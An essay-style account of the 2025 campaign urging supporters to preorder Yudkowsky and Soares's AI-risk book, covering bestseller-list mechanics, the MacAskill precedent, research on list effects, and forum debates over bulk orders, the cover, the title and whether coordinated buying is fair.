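# The 2025 preorder campaign for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

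## The book and how bestseller lists count sales

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book about the danger of artificial intelligence. It went on sale in the United States on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, and Soares is its president. From May 2025 until publication, MIRI asked its supporters to preorder the book, hoping that high first-week sales would put it on the bestseller lists.

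In a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quoted by MIRI (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares write that every person on Earth will die if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge resembling today's, and add that they are not exaggerating. Superintelligence is an AI much better than humans at nearly every mental task. They argue that developers grow modern AI instead of crafting it. An automatic training process adjusts the system until it performs well, and nobody chooses the drives that form inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those drives to be incompatible with human survival once the system is capable enough. They don't regard the outcome as settled, since nobody has built superintelligence yet. According to Penguin's page for the book, they call for an immediate halt to its development.

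Little, Brown and Company published the American edition, which Hachette Book Group's page lists at 272 pages and $30. The Bodley Head, part of Penguin's Vintage division, published the British edition with a milder subtitle, "The Case Against Superintelligent AI" instead of "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". The book is short, at about 60,000 words. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, the May 2025 post that opened the appeal on the forum LessWrong, Soares said they had written it for a broad audience. Most of their test readers knew nothing about the subject. An online supplement answers informed sceptics.

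### Why a research institute wrote a popular book

MIRI had addressed specialists for most of its history. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong. From about 2003, the institute worked instead on what researchers now call the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI pursue ends that people would endorse.

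MIRI told this history in its 2024 strategy update and was candid about the disappointments. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push of the previous three years had "largely failed". On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, opens with this episode.

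The public was more receptive than MIRI had expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs in *Time*, and the essay was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The US Senate majority leader opened a forum there by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday was. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, which made them more pessimistic about finding a technical solution in time. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought everything else was even less likely to. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it named "broad public communication and policy change" as its new top priority.

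Lisa Thiergart, one of the MIRI staff who had commented on the draft, disagreed in a note to the strategy update. She argued that MIRI was best at research, and thought technical arguments aimed at regulators, their scientific advisers and decision makers at the AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

In the communications plan that followed, MIRI (2024) was considering "a short, powerful book for general audiences", with a detailed online reference for the complications. MIRI's stated objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI. Policymakers were the main audience, and the public mattered because elected politicians want to please voters. MIRI also wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. It said it did not want to invest in Yudkowsky's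 personal fame and hoped to find another spokesperson, although a mass-market book with his name on the cover would tend to make him better known.

A reader under Soares's post asked why, if the danger was so urgent, the book should wait four months for a commercial publisher. A MIRI employee replied that self-publishing would have reached a much smaller audience and that a major publisher brought a conventional media tour. The employee acknowledged that the delay was a real drawback, but said September was about as fast as the industry moves and a more typical schedule would have taken another 3 to 20 months. Profit doesn't seem to have been a motive, since MIRI says that by the end of 2025 the costs of producing and promoting the book far exceeded any income from it.

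### How a new book gets onto a list

A bestseller list ranks books by the copies sold in a single week. The *New York Times* counts from Sunday to Saturday, and Little, Brown released the book on a Tuesday, which left five days of ordinary sales before the first count closed. Preorders make up for the short week because shops complete them when the book comes out, so orders from May, June and July all count as first-week sales. Soares cites his publishers for this rule. MIRI's *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* repeats it and gives 10,000 preorders as the level at which a place on the list became likely.

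The *Times* keeps part of its method secret. It says its rankings draw on sales figures from tens of thousands of physical and online shops, according to an Esquire article excerpted by beSpacific. It doesn't name the shops, so that nobody can pressure them or target purchases at them. Patrick Healy, the editor who oversees the list team, told Horowitz-Ghazi (2026), in *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists*, that the data cover most book sales in the country and that the lists should reflect "organic demand". Slate reported in 2004 that almost 4,000 bookstores sent the *Times* figures each week, as did wholesalers that supplied another 50,000 outlets, and that the list ranked books by copies sold, not dollars. Outsiders still don't know how the *Times* weights sales, for instance how much a sale at a small independent shop counts compared with one on Amazon.

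The secrecy follows past attempts to influence the list. When *Valley of the Dolls* came out in 1966, Jacqueline Susann befriended booksellers, worked out which shops reported to the *Times*, sent readers to them, and spent her own money there. In 1995 it emerged that a business book's authors had hired a firm to buy copies of the book, *The Discipline of Market Leaders*, in quantity. The *Times* responded that year by adding a dagger symbol, which it still prints beside titles with reported bulk orders, meaning large purchases by a single buyer.

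The dagger marks only some bulk purchases. Michigan Public's *What Bestseller Lists Really Tell Us About A Book's Popularity* (2019) explains that if a hospital orders copies for its staff directly from the publisher, no store records the sale and the list compilers never learn of it. If the hospital orders the same copies through the bulk department of a bookstore chain, the store reports the sale and the *Times* marks the book. The Republican National Committee bought Donald Trump Jr.'s *Triggered* through a chain in 2019, paying Books-a-Million $94,800 for probably around 4,000 copies, and the book got a dagger. It also sold about 71,000 copies that week, so it would very likely have made the list anyway.

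Smaller orders are harder to spot. Dennis Johnson, co-founder of the publisher Melville House, described services that buy 36 copies from a reporting store in Atlanta and 21 from one in Miami, so that no single purchase looks like a bulk order. Jane Friedman's *Gaming the New York Times Bestseller List* describes a cruder attempt on behalf of *Handbook for Mortals*, a young-adult novel by an unknown author. Someone telephoned shops, asked whether they reported to the *Times*, and ordered in bulk from those that said yes. The novel entered its list at number one, which surprised the publishing industry. MIRI's campaign instead asked individuals to buy copies for themselves and their friends and told them that bulk orders would not help, though it did coordinate when they bought.

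A book's rank also depends on its competitors. The *Times* ranks advice, how-to books and cookbooks separately from general nonfiction. ArtsJournal's *How Do The New York Times Bestseller Lists Actually Work?* reproduces a passage in which the staff who compile the rankings say that having many categories makes the lists more useful to readers and the competition between authors fairer. They say a picture book, for example, shouldn't have to compete with a cookbook. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore compete with memoirs, histories and political books, but not with diet books. Their book could make two lists, hardcover nonfiction and combined print and e-book nonfiction.

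BookScan counts printed books sold at the till. The market research firm Circana compiles the data, and the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* uses them for its own lists. Circana says BookScan covers about 85% of US print sales of trade books (roughly, books for general readers). According to Publishers Weekly's *Book Sales in the U.S. Are Stronger Than Ever* (2022), 1,300 retailers with more than 16,000 locations reported to BookScan in 2022, up from 638 retailers in 2004. BookScan gives the number of copies sold, while the *Times* publishes only ranks. It leaves out e-books, copies that publishers sell directly and sales at shops that don't report, and no complete count of any book's sales exists. It also can't show where people bought a book, because the data come only in aggregate, as the American Booksellers Association's *Circana BookScan Overview* notes.

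The two systems can produce very different rankings. In the week that ended on 20 August 2022, Peggy Rowe's *Vacuuming in the Nude* was first among new hardcover nonfiction by BookScan's numbers, according to the following week's edition of Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2022). The New York Times' *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2022) ranked it eleventh for the same seven days. A cookbook by a host on the shopping channel QVC was sixth by BookScan but not among the fifteen titles in the *Times*. The separate advice list would explain the cookbook's absence. Rowe's lower rank is harder to explain from outside, and it is a good reason not to treat a *Times* rank as a simple measure of copies sold.

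### The precedent of *What We Owe the Future*

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* launched that same week in August 2022, with a campaign much like MIRI's. MacAskill is a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the time and money available. His book argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In March 2022, five months before the American release, MacAskill (2022) told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in *Announcing What We Owe The Future* that preordering was probably the most valuable thing they could do for the launch.

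He asked anyone who planned to buy the book to order it right away, preferably in hardcover, which would help it more on the bestseller list than the Kindle edition. He asked people whose online followers were mostly outside the movement to wait until closer to the launch to post about it, because few people buy a book that far ahead. Anyone who sent in a receipt could win one of eight places in a video chat with the author. When asked whether some shops were better than others, the campaign said it wanted orders spread across different booksellers and expected people's ordinary buying habits to produce that spread.

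MacAskill gave much the same reasons that MIRI would give three years later. Preorders count toward first-week sales, a place on the list brings readers and press, and early demand persuades shops to stock more copies. He worried that booksellers would take his book for "just another philosophy book" and order very few. According to *What We Owe The Future EA April pre-order campaign*, the campaign's web page, Amazon had run out of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's earlier book on AI risk, and the book lost momentum as a result. Both appeals cite a 2004 study that found appearing on the *Times* list raised first-year sales by 13 or 14% on average, and by 57% for first-time authors. The smaller figure was the relevant one for MacAskill, who had already published *Doing Good Better*.

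The book entered the *Times* hardcover nonfiction list at number seven. The list was dated 4 September 2022 but covered the week to 20 August, a lag of about two weeks that is normal for the newspaper. The *Times* also marked the entry with a dagger. MacAskill's team said that some of the large orders were for people attending his events and others were for university reading groups, which had bought early in the summer to make sure the publisher printed enough copies. The team said these purchases were a minority of sales but gave no percentage.

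BookScan had counted 14,013 copies of the book by 27 August, 2,597 of them in the second week, which leaves about 11,400 up to the end of launch week. Publishers Weekly shows no rank for the book in its launch week, although 11,400 copies would have been enough for the top four, and offers no explanation. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that somewhere over 11,000 printed copies could be enough for seventh place in a late-summer week, and that sales then fell by more than three quarters. The forum appeal's share of those sales is unknown, because the launch had a lot of other publicity. Asterisk's *What We Owe The Future* describes advertisements everywhere, a profile in the *New Yorker* and reviews in most of the major papers.

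## The case for preordering

The campaign began with two appeals in May 2025. Soares published his on LessWrong on 14 May, and Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, wrote the institute's announcement. Both asked people to preorder the book four months before its release, for reasons related to bestseller lists and printing.

One argument for preordering is that it raises first-week sales and so the book's rank on bestseller lists, which has a big effect on how many people read it. Another is that early preorders affect how many copies the publisher prints. The print run affects how much stock the publisher and the shops have, which in turn, Soares wrote, affects how much they promote the book and how prominently they display it.

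The timing of a preorder mattered only for its effect on the print run. The first printing was due in mid-June and the second in mid-July, so an order placed in August was mostly too late to put more copies in shops. Both appeals therefore urged people to order immediately.

Soares had heard that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of making the list, depending on the competition, and that 20,000 would be "a big deal". Bensinger wrote that 20,000 would make a place almost certain, and that at 50,000 the book would be "the talk of the town". Neither gave the data behind these numbers. Ten thousand looks like a rule of thumb in the trade. Forte Labs' *My Book Building a Second Brain Is Open for Pre-Orders* set the same goal for a book due in August 2022, because "many sources" had said that extra print runs and press attention might follow at that point. The figure also fits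 the launch-week sales of MacAskill's book, though those included ordinary sales as well as preorders.

Soares thought the targets were within reach and small enough that each preorder made a difference. Bensinger added that individual purchases helped most until the book made the list. He also thought MIRI had an unusual advantage because it had spent twenty years building a community that few authors could match. Penguin Random House warns first-time authors that early preorders can be hard to get because readers hesitate to buy a book they know little about, but MIRI could ask people who had been reading Yudkowsky for years.

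Soares told LessWrong regulars that the book's content wouldn't surprise them, although he thought it put the arguments better than he and Yudkowsky ever had. For many of them, preordering was mainly a way to help the book reach other people.

### From readers to governments

Bensinger had talked to colleagues at MIRI about why the world was racing toward a technology they expected to be fatal. He reported two immediate reasons, that too few people know about the danger and that some who do are afraid of looking silly if they talk about it. A widely read book might help with both. He wrote that if public figures just started talking about the subject, people would stop feeling that they had to discuss it in hushed tones. He hoped that enough informed and emboldened people could then get humanity to change course. He thought this was possible because, in his view, people are usually too cautious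 about new technologies. Yudkowsky, whom he quoted, called the plan probably the best of the remaining desperate hopes "that you can do anything about today".

Two anecdotes offer some support for the part about silence. One reader who commented under Soares's post had spent six months contacting politicians as a volunteer. Some of the politicians already knew about the issue but couldn't interest their colleagues in it, and said it needed visible public support first. MIRI's Malo Bourgon passed advance copies of the book around Washington. He wrote in his June 2025 update, *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that many of the legislators, officials and staff he had spoken to declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private.

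Others endorsed the book publicly, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Shanahan said he was still sceptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction. Bourgon had expected fewer people to endorse a book with such a blunt title. All this makes it plausible that some people in government keep their worries to themselves. The claim that a bestseller would lead them to speak openly is the least supported step in the argument, and neither appeal included an estimate of how many readers it would take to move a government.

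### Which copies to buy

In a footnote, Soares passed on advice that hardcover preorders count for a little more than e-book preorders, but he mostly recommended buying whichever version people wanted. Nobody who replied to his post was sure why hardcovers should count for more. One commenter attributed this to the bestseller lists' secret formulas, and added that hardcover orders also encourage the publisher to print more copies. Another had never heard that the lists favour hardcovers, and assumed that print orders were better evidence of demand for print.

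A reader had also seen claims online that preorders hurt a book on Amazon because Amazon's rankings reward sales after launch. The reply was that MIRI and the publisher had looked into this and still thought people should buy the book whenever they thought of it, the sooner the better.

Many of the forum's readers live outside the United States. Someone in Germany who had ordered from a local bookshop was cheerfully told that the order counted. In August, Peter Barnett, another MIRI employee, wrote more precisely that American preorders count most for the bestseller lists. The campaign was targeting American lists, so a German order probably did little for them, though it may have helped the book in other ways.

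Bulk orders caused the most confusion. Soares first wrote in a footnote that bulk preorders "don't count, and in fact hurt". One reader had just ordered ten copies to give away, which seemed to him the most cost-effective way to help that he had seen in a long time. When another commenter pointed him to the footnote, he wrote that he guessed he would cancel. A third person thought that a few copies for friends and family were probably fine, and that the list compilers would just filter out large orders meant to inflate sales. Soares then edited the footnote, removing the claim about harm and saying instead that the compilers distinguish bulk preorders and discount them.

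The original wording had probably reduced the campaign's sales. Bourgon acknowledged in June that it had "worried some people unduly", and said that orders of five to ten copies were generally fine. He said anyone who needed a large number for an event should write to MIRI, which would direct them to the proper channels. Barnett later gave more than 50 copies as an example of an order that the list compilers might penalise. Nobody said what would happen to an order of 25, and MIRI may not have known, since the *Times* keeps its rules secret. Both men told supporters not to buy copies that nobody would read.

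### The appeal over the summer

In May, MIRI wanted its supporters to do more than preorder. Soares asked people with famous friends to help him get endorsements, and said that endorsements received by 30 May could still be printed in or on the book. He offered to coordinate the timing of posts with anyone who had a large online following. He also suggested that the summer might be a good time for readers to tell friends and family what they thought about AI.

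By the time of Bourgon's update, some of the publisher's staff had expressed surprise at the strength of early preorders, even though they had already expected the book to do well. Bourgon couldn't tell how much of the demand was an initial burst that MIRI would be unable to repeat, and he described a place on the lists as "far from certain". MIRI had also started to reward people who preordered with special events. Soares held a question-and-answer session for them at LessOnline, a conference linked to LessWrong. MIRI's newsletter of 3 July announced two more sessions, both online. Soares would talk with Tim Urban, who writes the blog *Wait But Why*, on 10 August, and both authors would take questions in September.

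Rewards like these are common in publishing. Penguin Random House gives the example of Mindy Kaling's second book. People who preordered it got a pin and some of her favourite licorice, and the book launched at number one on the *Times* list. MIRI offered time with the authors, which suited buyers who already knew their work.

MIRI had also hired publicists and set aside what one commenter on LessWrong called a healthy advertising budget. Its *IABIED: Advertisement design competition* (2025) invited volunteers to submit designs by 10 August and offered up to four prizes of $1,000 for work that MIRI used, including on a San Francisco billboard and in the subways of Washington or New York. MIRI acknowledged that a good design was worth far more than the prize, which it regarded as a thank-you to people donating their effort.

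Peter Barnett's *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 August, after both printing dates had passed, and based its case only on the bestseller lists. Barnett wanted the public and policymakers to read the book, and argued that preorders would help by getting it onto those lists. He noted that he was writing in a personal capacity and did not work on MIRI's communications team or on the book.

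"Preorders matter" was one employee's heading, not a MIRI slogan. The phrase doesn't appear in Soares's post, Bensinger's announcement, or the later updates, but it is a fair summary of what they all meant. Soares called preorders "valuable", and Bourgon and the July newsletter called them "exceptionally helpful".

Michael Dickens, a forum member, responded to Barnett with an example of the appeal working as its makers hoped. He had recently ordered the book and used it as an occasion to talk to his parents about AI risks, which he had been hesitant to do. They were more receptive than he expected, and they ordered the book too.

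On 16 September, MIRI switched from asking supporters to order early to asking them to buy the book that week. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) told supporters that "this week matters a lot" and suggested buying a few copies as Christmas presents. It also asked people to review the book on Amazon and Goodreads, and offered reading groups discussion questions and possibly free copies.

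### What a place on the list is worth

The appeal assumed that a place on the list brings in readers. This is hard to test because books get onto the list by selling well. Alan Sorensen, an economist then at Stanford, found two ways around this problem in *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety* (2007). His July 2006 working paper gives the details. He used BookScan's weekly figures for more than 1,200 hardcover fiction titles released in 2001 or 2002.

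His first method used errors in the *Times* list. The newspaper estimated sales from a sample of shops and sometimes left out a book that had outsold the title in fifteenth place. Sorensen compared 44 books that entered the list between thirteenth and fifteenth place with 75 that should have done so but didn't. Sales of the listed books fell by an average of 7.6% from the week before, and sales of the omitted books fell by 22.7%. So a listed book sold about 19% more that week than it would have otherwise. With so few books, though, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

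The second method used all the books and compared each one with its own earlier sales. At the time, the printed list reflected sales from three weeks before, so Sorensen had several weeks of sales figures for each book before it could appear there. New hardcovers usually sell best in their first few weeks and then decline steadily. A first appearance on the list slowed that decline by 8.7 percentage points for a week, and later weeks on the list had no detectable effect. Books near the top gained no more than books near the bottom, though Sorensen cautioned that the top books are often ones everybody expected to find there. Soares had written about the ranking of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but this evidence suggests that being on the list at all matters more.

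The averages combine very different results for new and established authors. For well-established novelists, a place on the list made no discernible difference. For the eleven first-time authors who made it, the gain in the first week averaged 35 percentage points, against 5 for everyone else. Sorensen's explanation is that people learn about unfamiliar authors from the list, whereas they already expect the next John Grisham novel to be a bestseller. He called the list "free advertising for new authors" in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Surprising Impact of the Bestseller List*.

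Sorensen translated these results into about 14% more sales over a year for an average listed book and 57% for a first-time author, the figures MacAskill's campaign had quoted. Both seem too high. On Sorensen's assumption that each week's sales are 70% of the previous week's, a first novel that sells 10,000 copies in its first week would sell about 33,300 in a year. The first-time author's boost in week four would add roughly 5,700 copies, which is 57% of the *first week's* sales but only 17% of the year's. The working paper's formula doesn't divide by the year's total. Dividing by it lowers the gain for an average book from about 14% to about 4%.

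*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was its authors' first mass-market book, so the larger effect is more relevant, if results from eleven novels carry over to nonfiction two decades later. The results also allow a rough check on Soares's claim that each preorder made a difference. Suppose the final total was equally likely to fall anywhere between 5,000 and 15,000, and the book needed 10,000 to make the list. One more order would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether it did. If making the list added 5,700 sales, that order would add a little over half a copy on average, beyond the one the supporter bought. Soares was therefore right that single orders counted, but their effect on sales was modest.

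The working paper also provides weak evidence against MIRI's argument about shop displays. Booksellers told Sorensen that they abruptly stop promoting a book in their shops when it drops off the list, yet he found that dropping off had little effect on sales. The evidence is only weak because those books had already been on sale for weeks, while MIRI was thinking about whether shops would stock and display an unfamiliar book at launch.

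When Oprah Winfrey chose a novel for her television book club, the effect on sales was "many times bigger" than that of the bestseller list, Sorensen told Stanford. Ordinary readers' opinions can also help people find a book. In *Bestseller Lists and the Economics of Product Discovery* (2017), he reviewed research on both user reviews and bestseller lists, at a time when more than 800 new books came out in an average week. MIRI's appeals gave less space to requests for famous endorsers and Amazon reviews than to preorders, but this evidence suggests that a recommendation from someone with a very large audience could have raised sales more than a place on the list.

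## Doubts and replies before publication

Many people who answered the appeal said only that they had preordered. One LessWrong reader called preordering a very cheap way to gain a little influence over the long-run future. The volunteer who had been contacting politicians expected the book to help with those who thought the issue was too complex for the public and those who lacked the resources to look into it. Others offered to translate the book into Russian or Korean, and one was willing to pay to get the Chinese translation started sooner.

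Some readers wanted help with conversations about AI risk, like Michael Dickens, who had used his order to raise the subject with his parents. They had found that ordinary people often listened politely and then changed the subject. One reader's father had been far more horrified that his child wasn't saving for retirement than that his child didn't expect anyone to survive the next couple of decades.

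At least one reader gave a comment by tanagrabeast as the reason for preordering. The quoted lines said that an early draft made it possible to trace a continuous line from AI grown by a blind process to drives that nobody could have anticipated. The recommendation wasn't independent, because tanagrabeast acknowledged having played a small part in the book and is listed as Lead Media Analyst at MIRI on their LessWrong profile.

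The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had read a draft, passed the request on to the readers of his blog. He was less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares, and suspected that they had overlooked practical bottlenecks in their scenario of self-replicating nanotechnology. But he thought that even someone who agreed with only a quarter of the book would be convinced that governments should be more cautious about AI. Will Kiely, who had ordered several copies on the day of Soares's announcement, shared Aaronson's post on Facebook and encouraged everyone he knew to preorder.

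### A book for newcomers, sold to experts

Soares granted in his announcement that it would make sense to reserve judgement until after reading the book, and some people did. One of Aaronson's commenters decided to wait because he thought Yudkowsky's forecasting record was very poor. He wrote that Yudkowsky had once been certain that superhuman AI would not require large amounts of data.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called niplav admitted finding the launch advertising annoying and asked Barnett whether the book advanced the public debate. niplav wanted to know whether someone who had read nearly everything by MIRI, and much by its critics, would find better defences of MIRI's arguments in the book, and whether MIRI's long-standing opponents would praise it as more than a good summary.

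Barnett wasn't sure how much he could reveal before the launch. He said the book was mainly for policymakers and the public and didn't try to cover fifteen layers of argument. He expected niplav to find at least something new in it. He didn't know whether to expect it to convince the detractors, but he thought stating the arguments more clearly was still progress. His candid reply gave an expert little reason to buy the book for personal use. niplav said it was the kind of answer they had wanted, promised to sleep on the preorder, and looked forward more to the online appendices.

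A LessWrong reader who had already preordered the book thought the announcement's tone was off. Soares had quoted Bensinger and mentioned other impressed MIRI staff, who already agreed with him. The reader wanted to know how many informed sceptics had seen the draft, meaning people who accept that AI could cause extinction but not that it almost certainly would. If MIRI had recruited such critics, the reader thought the announcement should have reported their reactions.

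Soares replied that the focus groups were mostly newcomers because newcomers were the book's intended audience, and that the arguments MIRI had refined with sceptics would go into the online supplement. He had quoted Bensinger only to suggest that forum regulars might also benefit from the book, and he edited the post to clarify this. Another commenter guessed that more than 100 people with many different viewpoints had commented on drafts.

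One participant worried that writing for outsiders would make MIRI good at eloquent allegories but leave it no time for the technical explanations that convince experts, whose support would help win a treaty. The participant gave the example of a 2022 objection by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano had argued that AI training is more like animal breeding, in which people deliberately select for the traits they want, than like natural selection, MIRI's usual comparison. A commenter who spoke partly on MIRI's behalf tried to answer the objection and insisted that he would never tell people something false to bring them to the right conclusion.

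Bourgon's list of endorsements in June started a related argument. A critic pointed out that MIRI could approach any number of famous people and publish only the favourable replies. Someone compared the endorsements to a job applicant's references, which are useful even though the applicant picks them. The critic answered that applicants have to choose from the few people who know their work.

A MIRI employee then explained that the institute had mostly chosen early readers whose endorsements would help, without knowing whether they would like the book. The employee would have expected Bernanke, Shanahan and the security expert Bruce Schneier to disagree with it. MIRI had sent out few copies and heard few negative reactions, though some of the people who never replied may have disliked what they read. One commenter had given an advance copy to a childhood friend, the son of a prominent economist,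 and the recommendation reached Bernanke that way. The endorsements are therefore decent evidence that prominent outsiders would take the book seriously but, as one of MIRI's defenders conceded, very little evidence of whether its argument is correct.

Another commenter expected the book to persuade almost no sceptics who had already voiced an opinion. A defender replied that most such people have never thought about the subject in detail. Francis Fukuyama, for instance, had dismissed the risk when an interviewer pressed him, but later took it more seriously. The other side named people with more settled views who could be valuable allies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan.

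Since the book was for newcomers, forum readers couldn't use their own reactions to judge how well it would work. The focus groups were the best evidence, but Soares's reply didn't describe their reactions.

### The cover

Many LessWrong readers disliked the American cover, which had white and grey lettering on black. One at first thought the book was self-published. Another complained that the authors' names were too large for people without Stephen King's following, and that a red design made the words "kill us all" hard to read. This reader reasoned that if the cover accounted for a fifth of the book's impact, MIRI should be willing to spend well over $100,000 on it. A former graphic designer posted three alternatives. A longtime reader of the forum created an account just to agree.

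One defender looked up bestsellers on similarly big subjects, such as Madeleine Albright's *Fascism: A Warning* and Bill Gates's *How to Avoid a Climate Disaster*, and found that their covers were mostly plain lettering too. Another argued that a publisher as old as Little, Brown employs competent designers. Most voters disagreed with that comment, and one critic wanted the cover tested against alternatives before deferring to the professionals.

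Forum readers were probably poor judges of the cover. British commenters disagreed about the cover of their own edition, which showed an Esc key. One thought it suited British nonfiction, while another took it for an automatic placeholder and ordered the American edition. The most sensible suggestion was to ask the sort of people who buy books in airports. MIRI's side replied that covers involve many stakeholders and that authors rarely have the final say over artwork.

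In early June, traders on Manifold's play-money prediction market *Yudkowsky & Soares change the book cover* (2025) gave the book about a 74% chance of becoming a *New York Times* bestseller if the American cover changed, and about 52% if it didn't. The 22-point gap doesn't show how much a better cover would have helped, because traders may have thought that a publisher willing to redesign the cover would also promote the book harder. Traders also expected a change, but the American cover stayed the same, as Manifold recorded in September. The British cover got minor adjustments.

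### The title and the wait

Opinions on the title were more mixed. One LessWrong reader took it to express roughly 90% confidence in extinction and said that fewer than 1% of the researchers in an AI Impacts survey were that confident. The reader predicted that the title would put off almost everyone and thought "If anyone builds it, we lose control" would be easier to defend, but added that this might not matter for the campaign, because the book could find the 10,000 or so buyers it needed even if it repelled 99% of people. Someone else replied that most potential readers have no strong opinion and may pick up a book because its title makes a bold claim.

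On Aaronson's blog, John Baez joked that Yudkowsky knew the book wouldn't sell if its title gave only a "Nonnegligible Chance" that everyone dies. Aaronson replied that the title was a reasonable summary of Yudkowsky's belief that everyone dies by default if anyone builds it with anything like today's understanding. Tobias Maassen commented that he had no interest in the contents of a book whose title left out the fact that we will all die anyway. Aaronson called this "deeply stupid".

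Aaronson's paraphrase includes a qualification about today's understanding that Yudkowsky and Soares make in the book but left out of the title. People browsing in a shop see only the title, so the complaint about certainty is partly justified.

In late June 2025, Soares defended plain speaking more generally in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argued that if speakers seem ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful, but that listeners are more likely to take it seriously if speakers treat it as an obvious and serious threat. One reader agreed about the effect of seeming ashamed but thought it was a mistake to act as if a belief were obvious when the audience doesn't find it so.

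The endorsements may have been striking mainly because of the book's title. Several people commenting on Bourgon's list said that a retired general's praise for a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is startling, and that the same praise for a book with a vague, inoffensive name would attract much less interest.

The September release date also seemed odd for a book with such a stark warning. On Aaronson's blog, Steve Huntsman was sarcastic about the wait, and Aaronson gave much the same answer as MIRI. A LessWrong reader said preordering felt like ordering a copy of "Before Your Preorder Even Arrives, Everyone Dies".

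The person who first raised this under Soares's post was the kind of reader MIRI wanted. They had barely followed AI since GPT-3, had heard about the book from a terrified friend, and offered to read a digital copy that day. The MIRI employee who defended the schedule recommended several online introductions to read in the meantime, including MIRI's own essay *The Problem*. That was a reasonable substitute, but someone willing to read the book in May might have lost interest by September.

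### Where new readers should go next

In the weeks before publication, some people began to worry about what would happen if the campaign worked. Chana Messinger's *What are we doing about the MIRI book inbound?* (2025) suggested that the book might be a very big deal, a guess based mostly on the buzz, endorsements and billboards. Preorders reportedly stood at about 5,000, from which a chatbot had projected 8,000 to 15,000 first-week sales. Messinger didn't know whether that was a lot, but thought that if it was, organisations that train people to work on AI safety, such as BlueDot and MATS, should be ready for newcomers, and somebody should make a web page for people who had just finished the book.

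One reply questioned whether the existing organisations were the right place to send the book's readers. MIRI thinks that humanity needs an international treaty, and that much of what people call AI safety work is useless or harmful. Readers persuaded by its book might therefore need different projects, and perhaps a different community, from those that grew up between 2020 and 2024. The commenter added that many groups would not have expected such an unapologetic book to succeed, and that if it did, they should re-examine their ideas about how to communicate risk. This seems to me a correct reading of MIRI's aims, because a course that leads to a job at an AI company would poorly serve a reader who wants to halt AI development.

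Another commenter feared the attention the book would bring to LessWrong, whose members hold many unusual opinions, and imagined articles dismissing them as a doomsday sex cult with a bestselling book. The same commenter worried that AI risk would become a partisan issue, and thought Yudkowsky was a wonderful writer but not a relatable figurehead. Someone else doubted that the book would send many people to LessWrong, since MIRI didn't seem to be directing readers there and the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI were helping to run the British event.

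Some preparation did take place. Mox, a community space in San Francisco, preordered 50 copies and planned a signing with Soares for October. In *yams's Shortform*, yams, writing for MIRI, invited existing reading groups to apply by 22 September for support, which could include help running their sessions. The Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* is one version of the page Messinger had imagined. It offers the book's readers a newsletter and a reading list that includes the center's own textbook.

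### Whether coordinated buying is fair

The *Times* wants its lists to reflect organic demand, while MIRI was asking people to time their purchases so that the book would rank higher. On Manifold's *Will Yudkowsky and Soares' book get on the NYT bestseller list* (2025), a trader asked why the odds were so much better than for comparable books. A user called nikki attributed them to a "coordinated effort by rationalists" (the community around LessWrong) "to manipulate the bestseller list". This accusation deserves more discussion than the campaign's critics gave it. The user didn't develop it, and the trader replied with a sarcastic remark about Barnes & Noble customers. On a forum hostile to the movement, a poster called the appeal a "nice racket" for making its author rich and famous, but the accusation about money is weak, given that MIRI spent far more on the book than it earned.

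Some of MIRI's supporters already knew the book's arguments and bought it partly to raise its rank. The reader who ordered ten copies to give away was paying for publicity as well as books. But people who see a book on the list will reasonably assume that many buyers came across it and wanted to read it. The list also has a fixed number of places, so a book that gets on through a campaign pushes another off.

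In the campaign's defense, Barnett asked people to buy only copies that somebody would read, which rules out the worst abuse, buying piles of unwanted books. MIRI made its appeal in public, to individuals who spent their own money, and publishers routinely run preorder campaigns. Any author with a devoted following has the same advantage. One trader thought the list's safeguards would work against the book, because the trader had read that the *Times* requires sales from all over the country and expected most of the buyers to live around San Francisco.

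Barnett's rule doesn't settle the matter, because a supporter can buy a copy mainly to raise the book's rank and still read it. How far the campaign distorted the list depends on how many people would not have bought the book without the appeal, and nobody in these discussions had a figure for that. "Manipulate" seems too strong a word for asking willing readers to order early. But a high rank would be weaker evidence of spontaneous public interest in AI risk than the same rank for a book without an organised following.

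## List ranks, sales and public attention after launch

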